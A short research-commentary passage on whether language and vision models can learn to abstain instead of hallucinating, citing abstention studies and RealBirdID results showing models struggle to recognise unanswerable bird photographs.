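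False answers are still not inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This assumes that the model is uncertain when its answer is likely to be wrong. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a very strong instruction to abstain raised a measure of correct abstention from 1% to 41%, which suggests that this is sometimes true. The paper concludes that the models have signals of uncertainty and suppress them. If so, better scoring and instructions should help a lot.

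The RealBirdID results suggest that models have trouble recognizing which bird photographs are unanswerable, apart from any unwillingness to decline. Lawrence and colleagues measured AUROC by trying every threshold on the models' probabilities, and the unanswerable photographs still didn't stand out. The unequal mix of species may account for some of that, but rewarding a model for declining won't teach it which kingbirds can't be identified without hearing their call.

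*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trains models to withhold an answer when the image lacks the evidence, and tests them on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions without hinting that they may abstain. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies how instructions and later training change the reasons models give for refusing. Training a model to do this for birds would need photographs like those in RealBirdID, each with an expert's reason attached, but RealBirdID itself is meant only for testing.
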